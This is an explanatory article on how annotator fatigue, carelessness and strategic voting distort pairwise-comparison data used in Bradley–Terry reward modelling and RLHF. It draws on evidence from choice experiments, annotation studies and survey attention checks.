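# Fatigue, careless answers and strategic answers in learning from pairwise comparisons

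## What does learning from pairwise comparisons assume about the people who answer?

A pairwise comparison shows a person two options and asks which one is better, or which one they prefer. AI companies train chatbots on the answers. LMArena, a public website, shows visitors two anonymous chatbot replies and asks them to vote for one. It has used tens of millions of these votes to rank language models. Economists and market researchers run choice experiments, which are surveys in which people choose repeatedly between products or policies whose features the researchers vary. Some personality tests ask test-takers which of two statements describes them better.

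Pairwise comparisons are easy to answer, which explains much of their popularity. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had contractors compare short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They found that in some domains people could compare two clips more easily than they could score either one, and the average answer took three to five seconds. But each answer contains very little information, so learning from comparisons requires many of them. The usual rule for turning those answers into numbers works as intended only if people answer fairly carefully and honestly.

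### From one click to a reward model

Suppose an annotator (the person who answers the comparisons) sees the question "How do I get candle wax out of a tablecloth?" and two chatbot answers. The left one recommends freezing the wax, scraping it off and ironing the rest into a paper towel. The right one recommends hot water and is four paragraphs long. She reads both and clicks on the left one. The software stores the question and both answers, with the left marked as chosen and the right as rejected.

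Some interfaces collect more than a choice between two answers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes early language-model projects in which annotators graded their preference on an eight-point scale, from strongly favouring one answer to strongly favouring the other, though the developers reduced the grades to binary choices before training. To collect comparisons faster, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had about 40 contractors rank four to nine answers at a time. Ranking four answers yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36.

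To get from pairs to scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model. Each option has a utility, a number for how much the annotator values it. The chance that she chooses A over B depends on the utility difference, d = u(A) − u(B):

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

With a utility difference of 0, the chance of choosing either option is 50%. With a difference of 1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, so the chance of choosing the better option is 1/1.37, or 73%. With a difference of 3, it is 95%. Adding the same amount to every utility doesn't change these probabilities, since only differences enter the formula.

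*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, a survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), traces the model's formula to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952. It also interprets the formula as a description of how a person chooses. Each option has a utility, a random error is added to each utility, and the person picks the option with the higher total. The formula follows exactly if the errors are independent draws from the same Gumbel distribution, which is a skewed bell curve. Under this interpretation, anything that can go wrong with an annotator's answers has to be represented by these random errors.

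People can't compare every answer a chatbot might write, so developers train a reward model instead of estimating a separate utility for each answer. A reward model is a language model whose final layer has been changed to return a single score for a question and an answer. During training, it scores both answers in a stored pair, and the training procedure adjusts it to minimize −log P(chosen over rejected), using the scores as utilities. A click changes the scores more when the reward model gave that choice a lower probability. If the model already scores the chosen answer 3 points higher, the click hardly changes the scores. A click against a 3-point gap has about twenty times as much effect, so a mistaken click on an obvious pair changes the scores more than a mistaken click on a close one.

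In the last stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Other language models now supply some of the comparisons. Lambert says the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest systems is unknown.

### Four assumptions about the annotator

Anyone who fits this formula to clicks, and reads the result as what people want, has made at least four assumptions about the people.

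Learning from pairwise comparisons assumes that people have a preference before they answer and that it doesn't change while they work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, call this the stable target assumption, under which each pair has some fixed probability of one option being chosen over the other, and every label is a noisy sample of it.

Learning from pairwise comparisons assumes that a click reports the annotator's preference. In paid annotation, that preference is often a judgment under written guidelines, so an annotator who dislikes cautious answers but picks one because the instructions ask for caution is answering as intended. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some recorded answers reflect no preference. They say RLHF's unstated premises include that a preference exists and that the recorded answer captures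 it faithfully.

Another assumption is that errors are independent, so that a mistake on one pair doesn't make a mistake on the next more or less likely. Fang and colleagues note that statisticians often assume this of comparison data, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as independence across pairs with "no annotator effects". Ouyang and colleagues found that their comparisons were not independent. When they shuffled all the pairs from their rankings into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because comparisons from the same ranking task were so strongly correlated. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one ranking together. Some of that correlation would arise even with perfect annotators, since the same answer appears in several pairs.

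Finally, the error rate is assumed to depend only on the utility difference, and not on who is answering, the time of day, the side of the screen each option appears on, or how many comparisons the person has already answered.

Researchers doubted this last assumption from the start of modern reward learning. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the human answers uniformly at random, reasoning that people make some errors however large the gap between two clips. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that they did not explain where the 10% came from, and estimates the figure from data. Another approach multiplies the utility difference by a scale parameter, which is lower when choices are more random. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) uses such a parameter to represent an annotator's commitment,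 with 0 meaning that she labels at random and 1 that she follows the Bradley–Terry formula.

The two repairs do not describe the same person. The table gives the chance of choosing the better option under each.

| Utility difference | Bradley–Terry | 10% of answers random | Scale parameter halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 71% | 62% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 5 | 99% | 94% | 92% |

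Someone who answers one question in ten at random will pick the better option at most 95% of the time, however obvious the pair. If a person's scale parameter is halved instead, they need twice the gap between the options to reach the same accuracy, but they still get close to 100% when the gap is big enough.

### Fatigue, carelessness and strategy

Fatigue is a change in how someone answers, caused by having already answered many questions. It most directly breaks the assumption about error rates, because the same annotator errs more often at question 400 than at question 10 on pairs with the same utility difference. It also undermines the independence assumption, because errors cluster late in the session. The contractors in the robot and Atari experiments compared several hundred to several thousand pairs for each task, so long sessions are not unusual. Fatigue might also change the preference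 itself. Lambert lists as an open question whether repetitive labelling shifts what annotators prefer, in which case there is no stable target to estimate.

Careless responding means answering without enough regard to the content of the question, either at random or by a fixed habit. The annotator's choice then doesn't reflect a preference, even if she would have had one after reading the two answers. Random carelessness has much the same effect as the 10% in the table. The effect of a habit depends on the habit. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures*, a study of repeated questionnaires, mentions straight-lining, which is giving the same answer to every question. The equivalent here is always clicking on the left. If the software shuffles which answer appears on which side, a left-clicker's choices are effectively random. Shuffling doesn't help with an annotator who always picks the longer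 answer without reading it. Her errors all favor longer answers, so a reward model trained on them will learn to score longer answers higher.

Fatigue often makes people answer carelessly, and careless answers are a known problem in long questionnaires. But fatigue and carelessness can also occur separately. A tired annotator may read every word but judge less well, while another may stop reading at the first question, before getting tired.

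Strategic responding is giving an answer that differs from one's real preference in order to influence the result. An LMArena visitor responds strategically if they recognise a favourite company's model by its style and vote for it although the other reply was better. Like a careless answer, a strategic one is not a reliable sign of what the person prefers, but it takes attention, because the voter has to work out which reply serves their purpose. *More than just noise* makes a similar distinction in survey research between careless responding and impression management, where people shape their answers to look good. A strategic annotator can choose the worse option every time, whereas the Bradley–Terry model never gives that option more than a 50% chance of being chosen, however noisy the answers are.

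### Inconsistency that is nobody's fault

People who are attentive and honest also contradict themselves when two options are nearly equal, or when they have no settled view and form one on the spot. The Bradley–Terry model describes the first case well. If an annotator chooses the better option with probability p and sees the same pair twice, with no memory of the first time, the chance that she answers the same way both times is p² + (1 − p)². This is 91% at a utility difference of 3 and 61% at a difference of 1, so a careful, honest person with a real preference would reverse herself on about four in ten pairs of the latter kind.

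Learning from pairwise comparisons handles unsettled preferences less well. An annotator may favor brevity in the morning and thoroughness in the afternoon, and be sincere both times. One can average over her moods and call the result a weak preference, but the average depends on which mood she happened to be in when she answered each question.

Two reasonable annotators may also honestly disagree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a preference label as a judgment made under instructions, time pressure and some ambiguity. The plain Bradley–Terry model assumes that all annotators share one set of utilities and treats their disagreement as noise.

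These explanations can easily produce the same agreement rate, so the rate alone cannot separate them. The contractors who labelled the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If they all had identical tastes, read everything, and faced pairs with a utility difference of about 1.6, each would choose the better answer 84% of the time, and any two of them would agree on about 73% of pairs. The percentages would be the same if anyone who read a pair would choose the better answer, but the contractors answered a third of the questions at random. Neither picture is realistic, and the truth surely involves differences in taste as well.

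### What one click leaves out

A single click is even harder to interpret than a whole dataset's agreement rate, because the stored record is the same whatever the annotator's reason for clicking. If the annotator in the tablecloth example had chosen the hot-water answer, she might have been tired and misjudged it, clicked without reading, or wanted to reward long answers for reasons of her own. She may also have found the two answers about equally useful, or really preferred the hot-water one.

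When an annotator chooses the worse option, the error is more likely to be careless if the other option was clearly better than if the two were close. If an annotator answers 900 comparisons attentively and 100 at random, and the options in each pair differ in utility by 3, the attentive answers include about 43 errors and the random ones about 50, so a little over half of the errors are careless. If the difference is 1, the attentive errors rise to about 242 while the careless ones stay at about 50, so only about one error in six is careless. But an analyst needs to know the utility difference to use this pattern, and has to estimate it from the same answers. The pattern also doesn't help find the other 50 or so random answers, which look like attentive ones because the annotator happened to choose the better option.

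Collecting more comparisons solves only some of these problems. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a 2026 review of preference-learning theory, cites a result that choices between two options cannot reveal which types of annotator a mixed group contains, and that this requires rankings of three or more. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, whose paper proposes a hypothesis and has no data of its own, discuss when an annotator's temporary states average out. If the states vary independently and centre on the stable preference, they act as extra noise, and their effect shrinks as the dataset grows. If a shared condition, such as a heavy workload, pushes many judgments in the same direction, averaging does not remove the bias.

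The annotator's choices alone are not enough to tell the explanations apart. An analyst could also repeat some comparisons, note each one's position in the session, or record how long the annotator took. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses response times in a drift-diffusion model, which treats a choice as noisy evidence building up to a boundary and so predicts both the answer and the time taken. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, most preference datasets often include timestamps and sometimes an annotator identifier, but usually don't record time on task, breaks or workload.

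## Do people's choices get worse as the comparisons pile up?

In surveys with up to about 30 questions, people's choices usually get slightly worse or stay about the same, and sometimes they improve. Annotators who compare chatbot responses answer far more questions than that, and researchers know much less about them.

Most of the evidence comes from choice experiments, where researchers set the features of every option and know the order of the questions. They can therefore check whether late choices follow those features as closely as early ones do.

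### Fatigue as a falling scale parameter

The usual model of fatigue lets the scale parameter change with a question's position in the session. If λ(t) is the scale at question t, and d is the utility difference as before, then

P(A chosen over B at question t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(t) × d))

Suppose an annotator's scale is 1 at the start of a session and 0.7 at the end. If two options differ in utility by 1, her chance of choosing the better one falls from 73% to 67%. If they differ by 3, it falls from 95% to 89%. In this model, fatigue makes her choices more random but doesn't change her preferences.

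Economists often describe a fall in the scale, λ, as a rise in error variance. The model's random errors have a variance of π²/(6λ²), so a fall in λ from 1 to 0.7 roughly doubles the variance.

An analyst can estimate the scale in one part of a survey only relative to another, because doubling every utility and halving the scale gives the same choice probabilities. Researchers therefore fix the scale at 1 for one part, often the first question, and test whether it is higher or lower elsewhere. This comparison makes sense only if preferences stay the same from one part to the next.

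Practice raises the scale, because what people learn during a survey makes their later choices more consistent. *Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments* (Campbell, Boeri and colleagues, 2015) reviews earlier work and explains that people may learn both how the task works and what they themselves want. Learning what they want matters most when they have never had to put a value on the thing before. The scale at question 20 therefore reflects both learning and fatigue, so a scale that stays flat across the survey doesn't rule out fatigue.

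The order of the questions can also look like fatigue in the data. To get more information from each answer, some algorithms pick the pairs whose outcome the current model predicts least confidently, and these tend to be close calls. Suppose every pair has a utility difference of 2 in the first hour and 1 in the second. An annotator whose scale stays at 1 will choose the better option 88% of the time in the first hour and 73% in the second. An analyst who assumed the pairs were equally hard would conclude that the annotator's scale had halved. Something similar could happen if a chatbot improves during a labelling project and its answers become harder to tell apart.

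Researchers can avoid this by shuffling the questions separately for each person, so that no question always comes near the end. Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012), in *Not bored yet*, doubted that most earlier studies of fatigue had done so.

### Thirty pairs of presidential candidates

People answer the later questions in a long questionnaire faster and more uniformly. To find out whether the same happens with repeated choices, a team of political scientists ran six online experiments between February and May 2015. For the first five, they recruited 4,921 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them $1.25 each. The sixth had 1,613 participants from the commercial panel Survey Sampling International.

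Each respondent saw 30 pairs of invented candidates for US president and said which candidate in each pair they would prefer. A table listed 4 to 20 features of each candidate, such as their religion, their position on abortion and the car they drove. Every table included the candidates' party and education, and the software picked the other features at random for each respondent.

If people stop paying attention, the features in the table should matter less to their choices. The researchers therefore measured how much a candidate's party and education changed the chance of being chosen, averaged over everything else in the table. An effect of 0.263 means about 26 percentage points. They also calculated R², the share of the variation in choices that party and education explained between them. These are the results for the Mechanical Turk respondents:

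| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of party | 0.263 | 0.238 | 0.233 |
| Effect of education | 0.186 | 0.152 | 0.140 |
| R² | 0.104 | 0.079 | 0.075 |

Most of the drop came between the first and second tasks, including 0.025 of the 0.030 fall in the effect of party, about three quarters of the fall in the effect of education, and 0.025 of the 0.029 fall in R². People don't get tired after one question, so fatigue probably doesn't explain most of the decline. They may have read the first table more carefully and then settled into a routine.

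Between task 2 and task 30, the effect of education fell by 0.012 and the effect of party by 0.005. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.01, so chance could explain both. The researchers saw the same pattern in the commercial panel and for other features, such as the candidates' age and military service. Almost none of the Mechanical Turk respondents dropped out, so the stable results there can't be explained by tired people leaving.

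The results also don't suggest that tired respondents stopped reading most of the table and chose by party alone. If they had, the effect of party would have grown and the effect of education would have collapsed, but neither happened.

The researchers cautioned that this result might not generalise. Their respondents were experienced and motivated survey-takers, and fatigue might set in sooner among people who have rarely answered surveys on a computer or have less reason to pay attention. Choosing between candidates is also a familiar decision, and the researchers expected more fatigue with unfamiliar material, such as the elements of a complex policy proposal. They tested no more than 30 tasks and did not recommend using that many. Comparing two four-paragraph chatbot answers is surely more like judging a policy proposal than checking a candidate's party.

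### Other surveys found fatigue, learning or both

Economists who worry about fatigue often cite a 1994 study by Bradley and Daly, in which the scale fell significantly over a survey of up to 16 pairwise choices. That study used a single dataset. Daly later worked with Hess and Hensher to test for the same effect in several datasets from different countries, all with the questions in random order. Their model gave each question position its own scale parameter. They found no clear downward trend in any of the surveys, the longest of which had 16 choices. Allowing the scale to vary also made little difference to the surveys' main results, such as how much people would pay for an improvement.

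Hess and colleagues found that the relative importance of features changed from question to question, which might mean that people were discovering what they wanted as they answered. If so, the model with one set of utilities and a changing scale is too simple, even where there is no fatigue.

Earlier studies disagree about whether choices get worse. In one 12-question survey, the scale parameter was lower in the second half, meaning that choices were noisier. In two others, people became more consistent over the first six or nine questions and then less consistent. Another survey got its most reliable answers on the last of 16 questions, where most analysts would have expected the least reliable. A study that compared postal and online responses found that only the online group's answers got worse. This is a concern for annotation, because annotators also work on screens.

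A more recent health survey offers some of the clearest evidence of rising error variance. In *Testing a discrete choice experiment including duration to value health states*, Bansback, Hole and colleagues (2014) asked 1,799 people in the UK to choose between two imagined futures, each combining a set of health problems with a number of years to live. Everyone made 15 choices, in three groups of five. Each group came early for some people and late for others, so the difficulty of the questions did not depend on their position.

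With the scale set to 1 for the first five choices, it was 0.92 for the next five and 0.87 for the last five. For two options whose utilities differ by 1, the chance of choosing the better one fell from 73% in the first five choices to 70% in the last five. The error variance was about a third higher in the last five than in the first five. Bansback's team had already excluded 396 people who finished the survey in under three minutes, so this decline occurred among respondents who took at least three minutes.

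Even so, the health values estimated from the first five choices and from the last five had a correlation of 0.985. This is partly because the value of a health state is a ratio, the harm done by the health problems divided by the value of living longer, and a lower scale shrinks both by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. The preferences may have changed a little, since a test narrowly rejected the assumption that they were identical in all three groups. Late answers in the survey were less informative than early ones but still useful, and Bansback and colleagues recommended asking each person 10 to 15 questions rather than just five.

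Answers became slightly more consistent over the course of a Finnish survey. In *Valuing informal carers’ quality of life using best-worst scaling*, Nguyen, Jokimäki and colleagues (2021) asked 1,005 adults to read sets of seven statements about a carer's life and pick the best, worst, second best and second worst. Each person did this for eight sets, making 32 choices. The scale parameter, which rises as choices become more consistent, was about 7% higher in the last four sets than in the first four. For a pair with a utility difference of 1, that is equivalent to the chance of choosing the higher-utility option rising from 73% to 74%. The result also depended on how the sets were split, as the researchers found no significant difference when they compared the first one, two or three sets with the rest.

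Even when choices don't get much worse on average, a minority of people may tire badly. Campbell and colleagues looked for such people in an Irish survey about protecting rare fish in the Lough Melvin catchment. They divided the questions into early, middle and late phases, and used a statistical model to group respondents by how their choices changed between phases. About two thirds kept the same preferences and were equally consistent throughout. Most of the others seemed to learn in the early phase and tire in the late one.

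Suppose a third of annotators finish a session with a scale of 0.5, while the rest stay at 1. On pairs with a utility difference of 1, the whole group then chooses the better option 69% of the time. The figure would be the same if everyone's scale had fallen to about 0.8. A developer would need to tell these cases apart, because shortening everybody's sessions makes sense only if everybody is tiring. But Campbell and colleagues did not observe which respondents were tired. Their model could only assign each person a probability of belonging to each group.

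*Respondent Fatigue in Choice-Based Conjoint* (2024), a conference abstract from the survey software company Sawtooth Software, describes three market research studies that deliberately tried to exhaust respondents, with 32 choices in each study. The researchers asked respondents about their fatigue, set trap questions, and checked how well a model fitted the choices. They concluded that fatigue exists but has limited consequences for people who run such surveys. This agrees with the experiments on presidential candidates, though the abstract gives little detail to check.

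### When a change is not fatigue

Dall'Ora, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing the rota*, asked 1,449 British nurses to make 12 choices, each between two shift patterns. The patterns differed in pay, night work, weekends off, shift length, predictability and how much say nurses had over their shifts. As the survey went on, the nurses' dislike of having no whole weekends off grew stronger, while their views on night work and pay stayed much the same. A falling scale can't explain this change, because it would have weakened all of these preferences together.

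Dall'Ora's team offers three possible explanations. The first is preference sharpening, meaning that the nurses may have realised after a few choices how much their weekends meant to them. The second is fatigue, since tired nurses may have fallen back on the feature that was easiest to judge. The third is strategic updating, in which nurses may have started to think about how the survey would affect future rotas and exaggerated how much weekends mattered to them. The team says its design cannot distinguish between these explanations.

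When training a model on such answers, the right explanation matters because it affects which answers to trust. The late answers are the best ones if preferences sharpen with practice, but the early answers are better if people tire. If people start to exaggerate, their late answers may look consistent and still misrepresent what they want.

The evidence for the change is also fairly weak. Adding one overall trend across the 12 tasks clearly improved the model's fit, but adding two more parameters to let particular preferences change with the task number barely improved it further. The nurses' preferences were stable on the whole, and the survey was short, with a median response time of just over seven minutes.

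### Labelling for weeks

Annotation projects can last for weeks or months. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three native Setswana-speaking students as they labelled 3,565 Setswana tweets. The students marked each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to judge, rather than comparing pairs. After a short training round, they worked through seven batches of about 500 tweets, and the software recorded the time of every label.

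Agreement between the three students, corrected for chance, fell from 92 out of 100 in the first batch to 60 in the last. More than half of the decline came between the fourth batch, at 82, and the fifth, at 64. The students also repeated the same label in a row more often, which Abdulmumin's team calls autopilot behaviour. Their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 tweets during training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches.

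The increase looks like fatigue, but an attentive annotator could also produce runs of the same label this long. Neutral and negative tweets made up most of the final dataset, so some repetition is inevitable. Someone attentively labelling tweets in random order, with the final dataset's mix of labels, would produce runs averaging about 1.6 tweets. A batch with more neutral tweets than usual would produce longer runs. But all three students labelled the same tweets, and the increase was steadier for two of them than for the third. A change in the tweets alone would not easily explain that difference.

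(For pairwise comparisons the benchmark is simpler. If the software shuffles the sides, an attentive annotator's clicks on left or right should come in runs averaging two, whatever she prefers.)

The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the students had labelled a tweet. Agreement was 98 when all three labelled it within a minute of one another, and 65 when more than a day separated the first and last labels. The students spread their work out more as the project went on, and in the last batch the average gap between the first and last labels was over 20 days.

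The university calendar may explain much of this. The fifth batch coincided with tests and assignment deadlines, and the seventh overlapped with preparation for the end of the semester. The students may have been tired from studying rather than labelling, or they may have returned from long breaks with a slightly different idea of where neutral ends and negative begins. Abdulmumin and colleagues think that annotators who label a tweet at the same time share a context and a similar level of energy. But an agreement as high as 98 raises the question of whether the students sometimes sat together and talked about the tweets, even if the software hid their labels from one another.

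Agreement did not follow the students' working speed either. They sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable, and agreement fell most after their speed had levelled off. The study shows that quality can fall a long way during a labelling project. But it covered only three annotators on one project with a crowded calendar, so it can't show how much of the fall came from the number of tweets they had already labelled.

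### Errors that annotators share

A larger dataset averages out extra randomness in people's choices, but not a shift in preference that many annotators share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose one such shift, caused more by distress than by ordinary tiredness. Some annotators spend long periods reading about abuse, self-harm or violence, with high quotas and little support. The two authors suggest that this strain may lead annotators to prefer chatbot answers that immediately comfort and validate the user over answers that move on to practical help.

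Strain on annotators could bias a reward model towards comforting answers. Suppose annotators under strain make a fifth of the comparisons, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. That answer's overall share of choices then rises by 0.2 × 15 = 3 percentage points, say from 50% to 53%. A reward model trained on these choices scores the comforting answer about 0.12 higher than the other. That difference is small for a single pair, but if it recurs across thousands of conversations about grief or loneliness, training will repeatedly push the chatbot towards comforting answers.

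The share stays at 53% however many annotators work under the same conditions, even if their answers are statistically independent. Correlation between annotators causes a separate problem, which is that the data contain less information than their size suggests. If annotators work in groups of 200, and answers within a group have a correlation of 0.1, then 1,000 annotators provide about as much information as 48 independent ones:

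1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1) ≈ 48

The bias is then just as large but harder to measure. Checking whether annotators agree won't reveal it, since people whose preferences have shifted in the same way still agree. Testing the reward model on comparisons held back from training won't reveal it either, if the same annotators made them.

A shared shift can put the less preferred option ahead when a pair is close. A falling scale moves the choice probabilities towards 50% but leaves the preferred option ahead.

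These numbers are all illustrations. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that nobody has directly measured the correlation between RLHF annotators. Most of the public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers look at disturbing material all day. Some of these workers may also compare chatbot answers, or may encounter distressing conversations in the comparisons, but public sources don't show whether any strain has affected their choices.

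The paper also proposes a way to test the hypothesis. With annotator identifiers, an auditor could check whether each person's choices drift within a session, and whether many people's choices shift at the same time. The auditor would have to allow for changes in the topics, the guidelines and the chatbot that wrote the answers. If no drift remained after that, the hypothesis would be doubtful. Testing its most direct prediction, that annotators' preference for validating answers grows with their exposure to distressing content, requires records that only the companies and their contractors hold. The paper's proposed pilot study would instead score the emotional style of three versions of one open model on 200 prompts. This would test the measurements but not the effect of annotators' state.

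None of the studies described here measures how choices change over a long shift of RLHF comparisons. The short surveys are a poor guide to one, because extrapolating from them gives two conflicting forecasts, neither of which is believable. In the British health survey, the logarithm of the scale fell by about 0.07 with every five questions. If that continued, the scale would be about 0.25 by question 100, and an annotator would choose the better option only 56% of the time at a utility difference of 1. By question 400 she would be guessing. If her choices instead followed the pattern in the experiments on presidential candidates, she would be about as reliable at question 400 as at question 2.

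## How common are careless answers, and what form do they take?

Psychologists usually classify about one survey respondent in ten as careless, though published estimates run from 3% to 46%. For people who compare chatbot answers, only scattered figures exist, some from data that researchers had already cleaned. The form of carelessness matters as much as the rate, because only some careless habits produce errors that cancel out in a large dataset.

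### Careless habits with two buttons

On a questionnaire with five possible answers per question, a careless person can choose the middle option every time, repeat a pattern or tick boxes at random. A pairwise comparison has only two options, which leaves fewer ways to be careless. An annotator who isn't reading can click at random, always click the same side, alternate between left and right, or go by something visible at a glance, such as which answer is longer.

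Survey researchers have seen versions of most of these in questionnaires. *Careless Responding Threatens Factorial Analytic Results and Construct Validity of Personality Measure* (Kam, 2019) distinguishes people who answer at random from people who give the same answer every time. *Using heterogeneous sources of data and interpretability of prediction models* adds fixed patterns such as 1, 2, 1, 2. Even people who answer at random probably follow a loose pattern, because people can't produce truly random sequences, as Schroeders, Schmidt and Gnambs (2021) point out in *Detecting Careless Responding in Survey Data Using Stochastic Gradient Boosting*.

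Shuffling the sides makes any pattern of left and right clicks, including constant left-clicking, equivalent to random voting, but only if the software shuffles each pair separately. Showing each model equally often on both sides is not enough. For example, if model A's answer is on the left in odd-numbered questions and on the right in even-numbered ones, an annotator who alternates sides, starting on the left, will vote for model A every time.

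The table shows what happens to a pair with a utility difference of 1 if one answer in ten is careless. Attentive annotators choose the better answer 73% of the time.

| Careless habit | Better answer chosen, sides shuffled | Better answer chosen, if it is always on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Random clicks | 71% | 71% |
| Always left | 71% | 76% |
| Alternating | 71% | 71% |
| Always the longer answer, when that is the better one | 76% | 76% |
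| Always the longer answer, when that is the worse one | 66% | 66% |

When the sides are shuffled, the first three habits waste a tenth of the budget and make the gap between the answers look a little smaller, but the better answer still gets more of the choices. Shuffling doesn't affect the length habit, which gives the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the choices.

How common each habit is among annotators is hard to tell. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which recorded how people read pairs of answers before choosing, found no bias towards the first or second response. A large group of people who always clicked on the left is therefore unlikely, unless a similar number always clicked on the right, but such a test would not detect random clicking or alternating. LMArena can adjust its rankings for the length and formatting of answers, and *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026)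 notes that this shifts the models' scores. But the size of the shift doesn't measure carelessness, since attentive readers may also like longer answers, perhaps because they contain more.

### Why survey estimates vary so much

Many estimates come from instructed items, which tell people which answer to mark. In *More than just noise*, 1,112 Turkish students filled in a paper questionnaire in class. One item told them to mark "Neutral", and 126 of them (11.3%) marked something else. A single item is a crude test, because someone ticking five-point answers at random would pass one time in five, and someone who always marked the midpoint would always pass. An attentive student who misread the item would count as careless.

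Kam put five instructed items into an online survey of 436 students in Shanghai and excluded 59 of them (13.5%) as careless because they got fewer than three right. This is a better test, since a person answering at random has only about a 6% chance of passing. The rate is close to that of the Turkish students, even though they were unpaid volunteers with a research assistant in the room and the Shanghai students earned about $14 each for working online.

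Changing the threshold or the index can matter far more. *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Mental Health Problems Among University Students* examined 33,626 short questionnaires about students' moods. Only 0.13% took a second or less per question, but in 10.1%, the variation between answers fell below one of the cut-offs the researchers tried. An analyst could therefore report either figure as the rate of careless responding.

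Carelessness can also increase over the course of a long study. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* describes one study in which the share of very fast responses rose from 3% to 8% over 49 short questionnaires in a week. Practice also makes people faster, so carelessness may not explain the whole increase.

*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) applied three screens to an online poll of 11,114 US adults from November 2024. One used four trap questions to which the true answer is almost certainly no, such as whether the respondent had ever visited the International Space Station. Between 6% and 10% of respondents said yes to each question, and 18% said yes to at least one, so a single trap question would have found about half as many suspects as all four. Another screen, a commercial service that checked written answers and signs of inattention, among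 other things, flagged nearly half the sample.

The third screen would have removed the 64% of respondents who were not found in a national file of registered voters. Most of them had declined to give their name and address, and they seem to have been better respondents than the people who agreed. Someone answering honestly would hardly ever say yes to ten or more of 15 yes/no questions. Only 3% of those who declined did so, compared with 12% of those who agreed.

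These figures also combine careless answers with lies, because some people say yes to everything in the hope of qualifying for a paid survey. Mercer cites a 2023 study in which 8% of people on panels that anyone can join said yes to at least ten of 16 questions, compared with 1% to 2% on panels recruited by random sampling. Pew Research Center, which published both studies, explains in an appendix that members of open panels can take as many surveys as they like and collect a small reward for each. Annotators have the same incentive when a company recruits them through an open website and pays them per task.

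### Rates among people who judge chatbot answers

An attention check for pairwise comparisons usually pairs a normal answer with an obviously bad one. Someone clicking at random will pass half the time, so the share of random answers is about twice the failure rate.

*RSI Arena* (2026), a website where volunteers voted on chatbot answers, included some pairs in which one answer was off-topic to check whether voters were paying attention. Voters passed 100 of 102 of these checks in the first round and 161 of 167 in the second. A random vote passes half the time, so doubling the failure rates gives about 4% and 7% random votes, though with so few failures the real figures could be quite different. These volunteers, many of whom voted at an AI research conference, were probably keener than the average paid annotator. A glance is also enough to spot an off-topic answer, so someone could pass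 every check without reading closely enough to choose between two decent answers. The project's other vote checks rejected many more votes, 23% in the first round and 9% in the second.

*Play Favorites* (2025) reports over 97% accuracy on attention checks among annotators who scored individual chatbot answers. But the researchers had removed anyone who failed repeatedly and given their work to others, so the figure describes the finished dataset, not everyone who signed up. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected 972 comparisons of chatbot answers and discarded 151 (16%). The reasons included incomplete pairs as well as failed attention checks and other abnormal behaviour, so the share of careless answers could be well below 16%.

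None of these figures is a reliable estimate of the rate of careless answers in paid preference annotation. A rate between a few per cent and 15% would fit both these figures and the survey evidence, but this range is a guess.

### Pay and time limits

Annotators paid a fixed sum per comparison earn more per hour by reading less. An annotator who reads 240 words a minute needs two and a half minutes to read two 300-word answers. At 50 cents per comparison, she makes $12 an hour if she reads everything and $60 an hour if she picks an answer after 30 seconds. Hourly pay removes this incentive, but a strict quota can bring it back.

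Time limits can prevent annotators from reading a whole text. *CounterCount* (2026) used the crowdsourcing platform Rapidata to have people count things in pictures, and reports that the platform shows each image for at most 25 seconds. That may be enough for counting, but an annotator reading 240 words a minute would get through only 100 words of text. Since the same limit applied to every image, the study can't show whether more time would have improved the answers.

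Strict entry tests also reject some good annotators. *CounterCount* accepted annotators who fell slightly short of a perfect score on its screening questions, because requiring perfection would have rejected about a fifth of the excellent ones. Someone who gets 97% of questions right has only a 78% chance of getting eight in a row right.

The choice of platform may matter more than the hourly rate. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers, and on Mechanical Turk. On both, they paid $1.25 and admitted only people whose previous clients had approved more than 98% of their work. They suspected 8% of the Prolific participants and 84% of the Mechanical Turk participants of using a language model to write answers. Neither the pay nor the approval requirement can explain that difference, but the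 comparison doesn't show whether paying more would have helped.

### Letting a language model answer

Xu and Malkin collected their data in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who copied text from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted at least once for every open question, or who admitted to using a language model. They flagged 4 of 50 people on Prolific and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm their suspicions, and some of the Mechanical Turk participants may not have been independent people, since 41% had closely related internet addresses.

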